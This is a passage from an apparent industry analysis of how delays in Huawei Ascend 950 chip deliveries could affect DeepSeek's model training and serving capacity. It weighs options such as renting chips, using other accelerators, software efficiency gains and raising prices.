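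If DeepSeek trains V5 on the Ascend 950, as STAR Market Daily reported in November, a delay would affect training directly. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 27,000 of the 950DTs for 90 days, or 50,000 for 49 days. Frequent breakdowns could extend the 49-day run to 146 days. At 10,000 chips a month, Huawei would deliver 27,000 in less than three months, so even a slow delivery could provide enough for V5 fairly early. DeepSeek could not use those chips to serve users during the run, and probably not during many months of experiments before it.

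### Ways to cope

DeepSeek could use the more plentiful 950PR for prefill and keep all its 950DTs for decode. The December measurements suggest that this would help less with agents, because most of their input was already in the cache and needed no prefill. It would help more with new documents. DeepSeek could also use 950PRs for decode, but their memory is slower, so replacing 10,000 of the 950DTs would take up to 25,000 950PRs, plus additional power and network equipment.

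Huawei could also offer weaker versions of the 950DT itself. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei sorts both compute dies and memory stacks by quality and pairs the weaker ones with each other. Accepting these chips might get DeepSeek more cards sooner, but a cluster with several grades of chip is harder to use efficiently because the slowest chips delay the others whenever they work together.

DeepSeek has enough money to rent capacity, but many of the best chips it could rent in China are Ascend 950s made in the same factories as the chips it ordered. If Huawei's cloud keeps 10,000 of the 950DTs and rents them to DeepSeek, DeepSeek gets chips ahead of other customers, but China's total supply stays the same. Renting Nvidia chips abroad would give DeepSeek capacity that doesn't come out of that supply. Those chips are best suited to serving foreign users and to research that involves no customer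 data.

Other Chinese companies have delivered many accelerators. Cunningham cites estimates of 142,000 from Cambricon in 2025 and about 52,000 from Iluvatar CoreX by the middle of the year. These chips use different software, connections and number formats, so DeepSeek can't simply add them to an Ascend cluster. It could give them separate jobs, such as running evaluations or serving smaller models, and save its Ascends for the rest. Its relatively few engineers would have to adapt the software for each type of chip. That effort makes sense for a supplier that can deliver tens of thousands of chips, but hardly for one that can deliver only a few thousand.

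The quickest solution would be to use the Nvidia chips DeepSeek already has, since its software already works on them. But using them for inference would leave less time for training. Even if all 20,000 H100-equivalents in Liang's figure were Nvidia hardware that DeepSeek could use for inference, they would provide only a quarter of the order's arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek also can't count on buying many more, since Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China.

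More efficient software and models could help much more. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how quickly V4-Pro's performance improved after its release. On Nvidia's B200, better software alone multiplied output per megawatt by about 1.7 in six weeks. AMD's MI355X became more than 100 times as fast within a month, but it started from a barely usable version. If DeepSeek achieved a 1.7-fold gain on the 950DT, about 94,000 chips could do the work of 160,000. At 10,000 chips a month, DeepSeek would have that much capacity more than six months earlier.

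Such a gain may be harder on Ascend now. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with these chips in mind, so it has probably already made the easiest improvements. It could still save capacity by moving users from Pro to Flash. On Cunningham's estimates, the same chips can process three and a half times as many tokens with Flash as with Pro, and the July update shows that a small model can outperform an earlier version of a large one. But users with the most difficult tasks will want the best model available, and people tend to use more tokens when they are cheaper.

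DeepSeek can also ration its existing computing capacity by raising prices and limiting usage. This works immediately and needs no new hardware, but competition makes higher prices hard to sustain, particularly when other companies offer exactly the same model. Liang told investors that Chinese prices were already low enough for a price war and that he expected only three or four serious competitors to survive.

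That competition is partly due to V4's very open licence, which allowed Alibaba's cloud to match DeepSeek's prices for both versions from the start. If DeepSeek runs out of capacity, many users can get the same answers from Alibaba or Tencent, and companies with their own servers can run the model themselves. This is probably users' best protection against a delay. But DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs the model on its own machines, and the cloud providers need accelerators too. If they buy more 950DTs to serve DeepSeek's users, DeepSeek's own order could take even longer.
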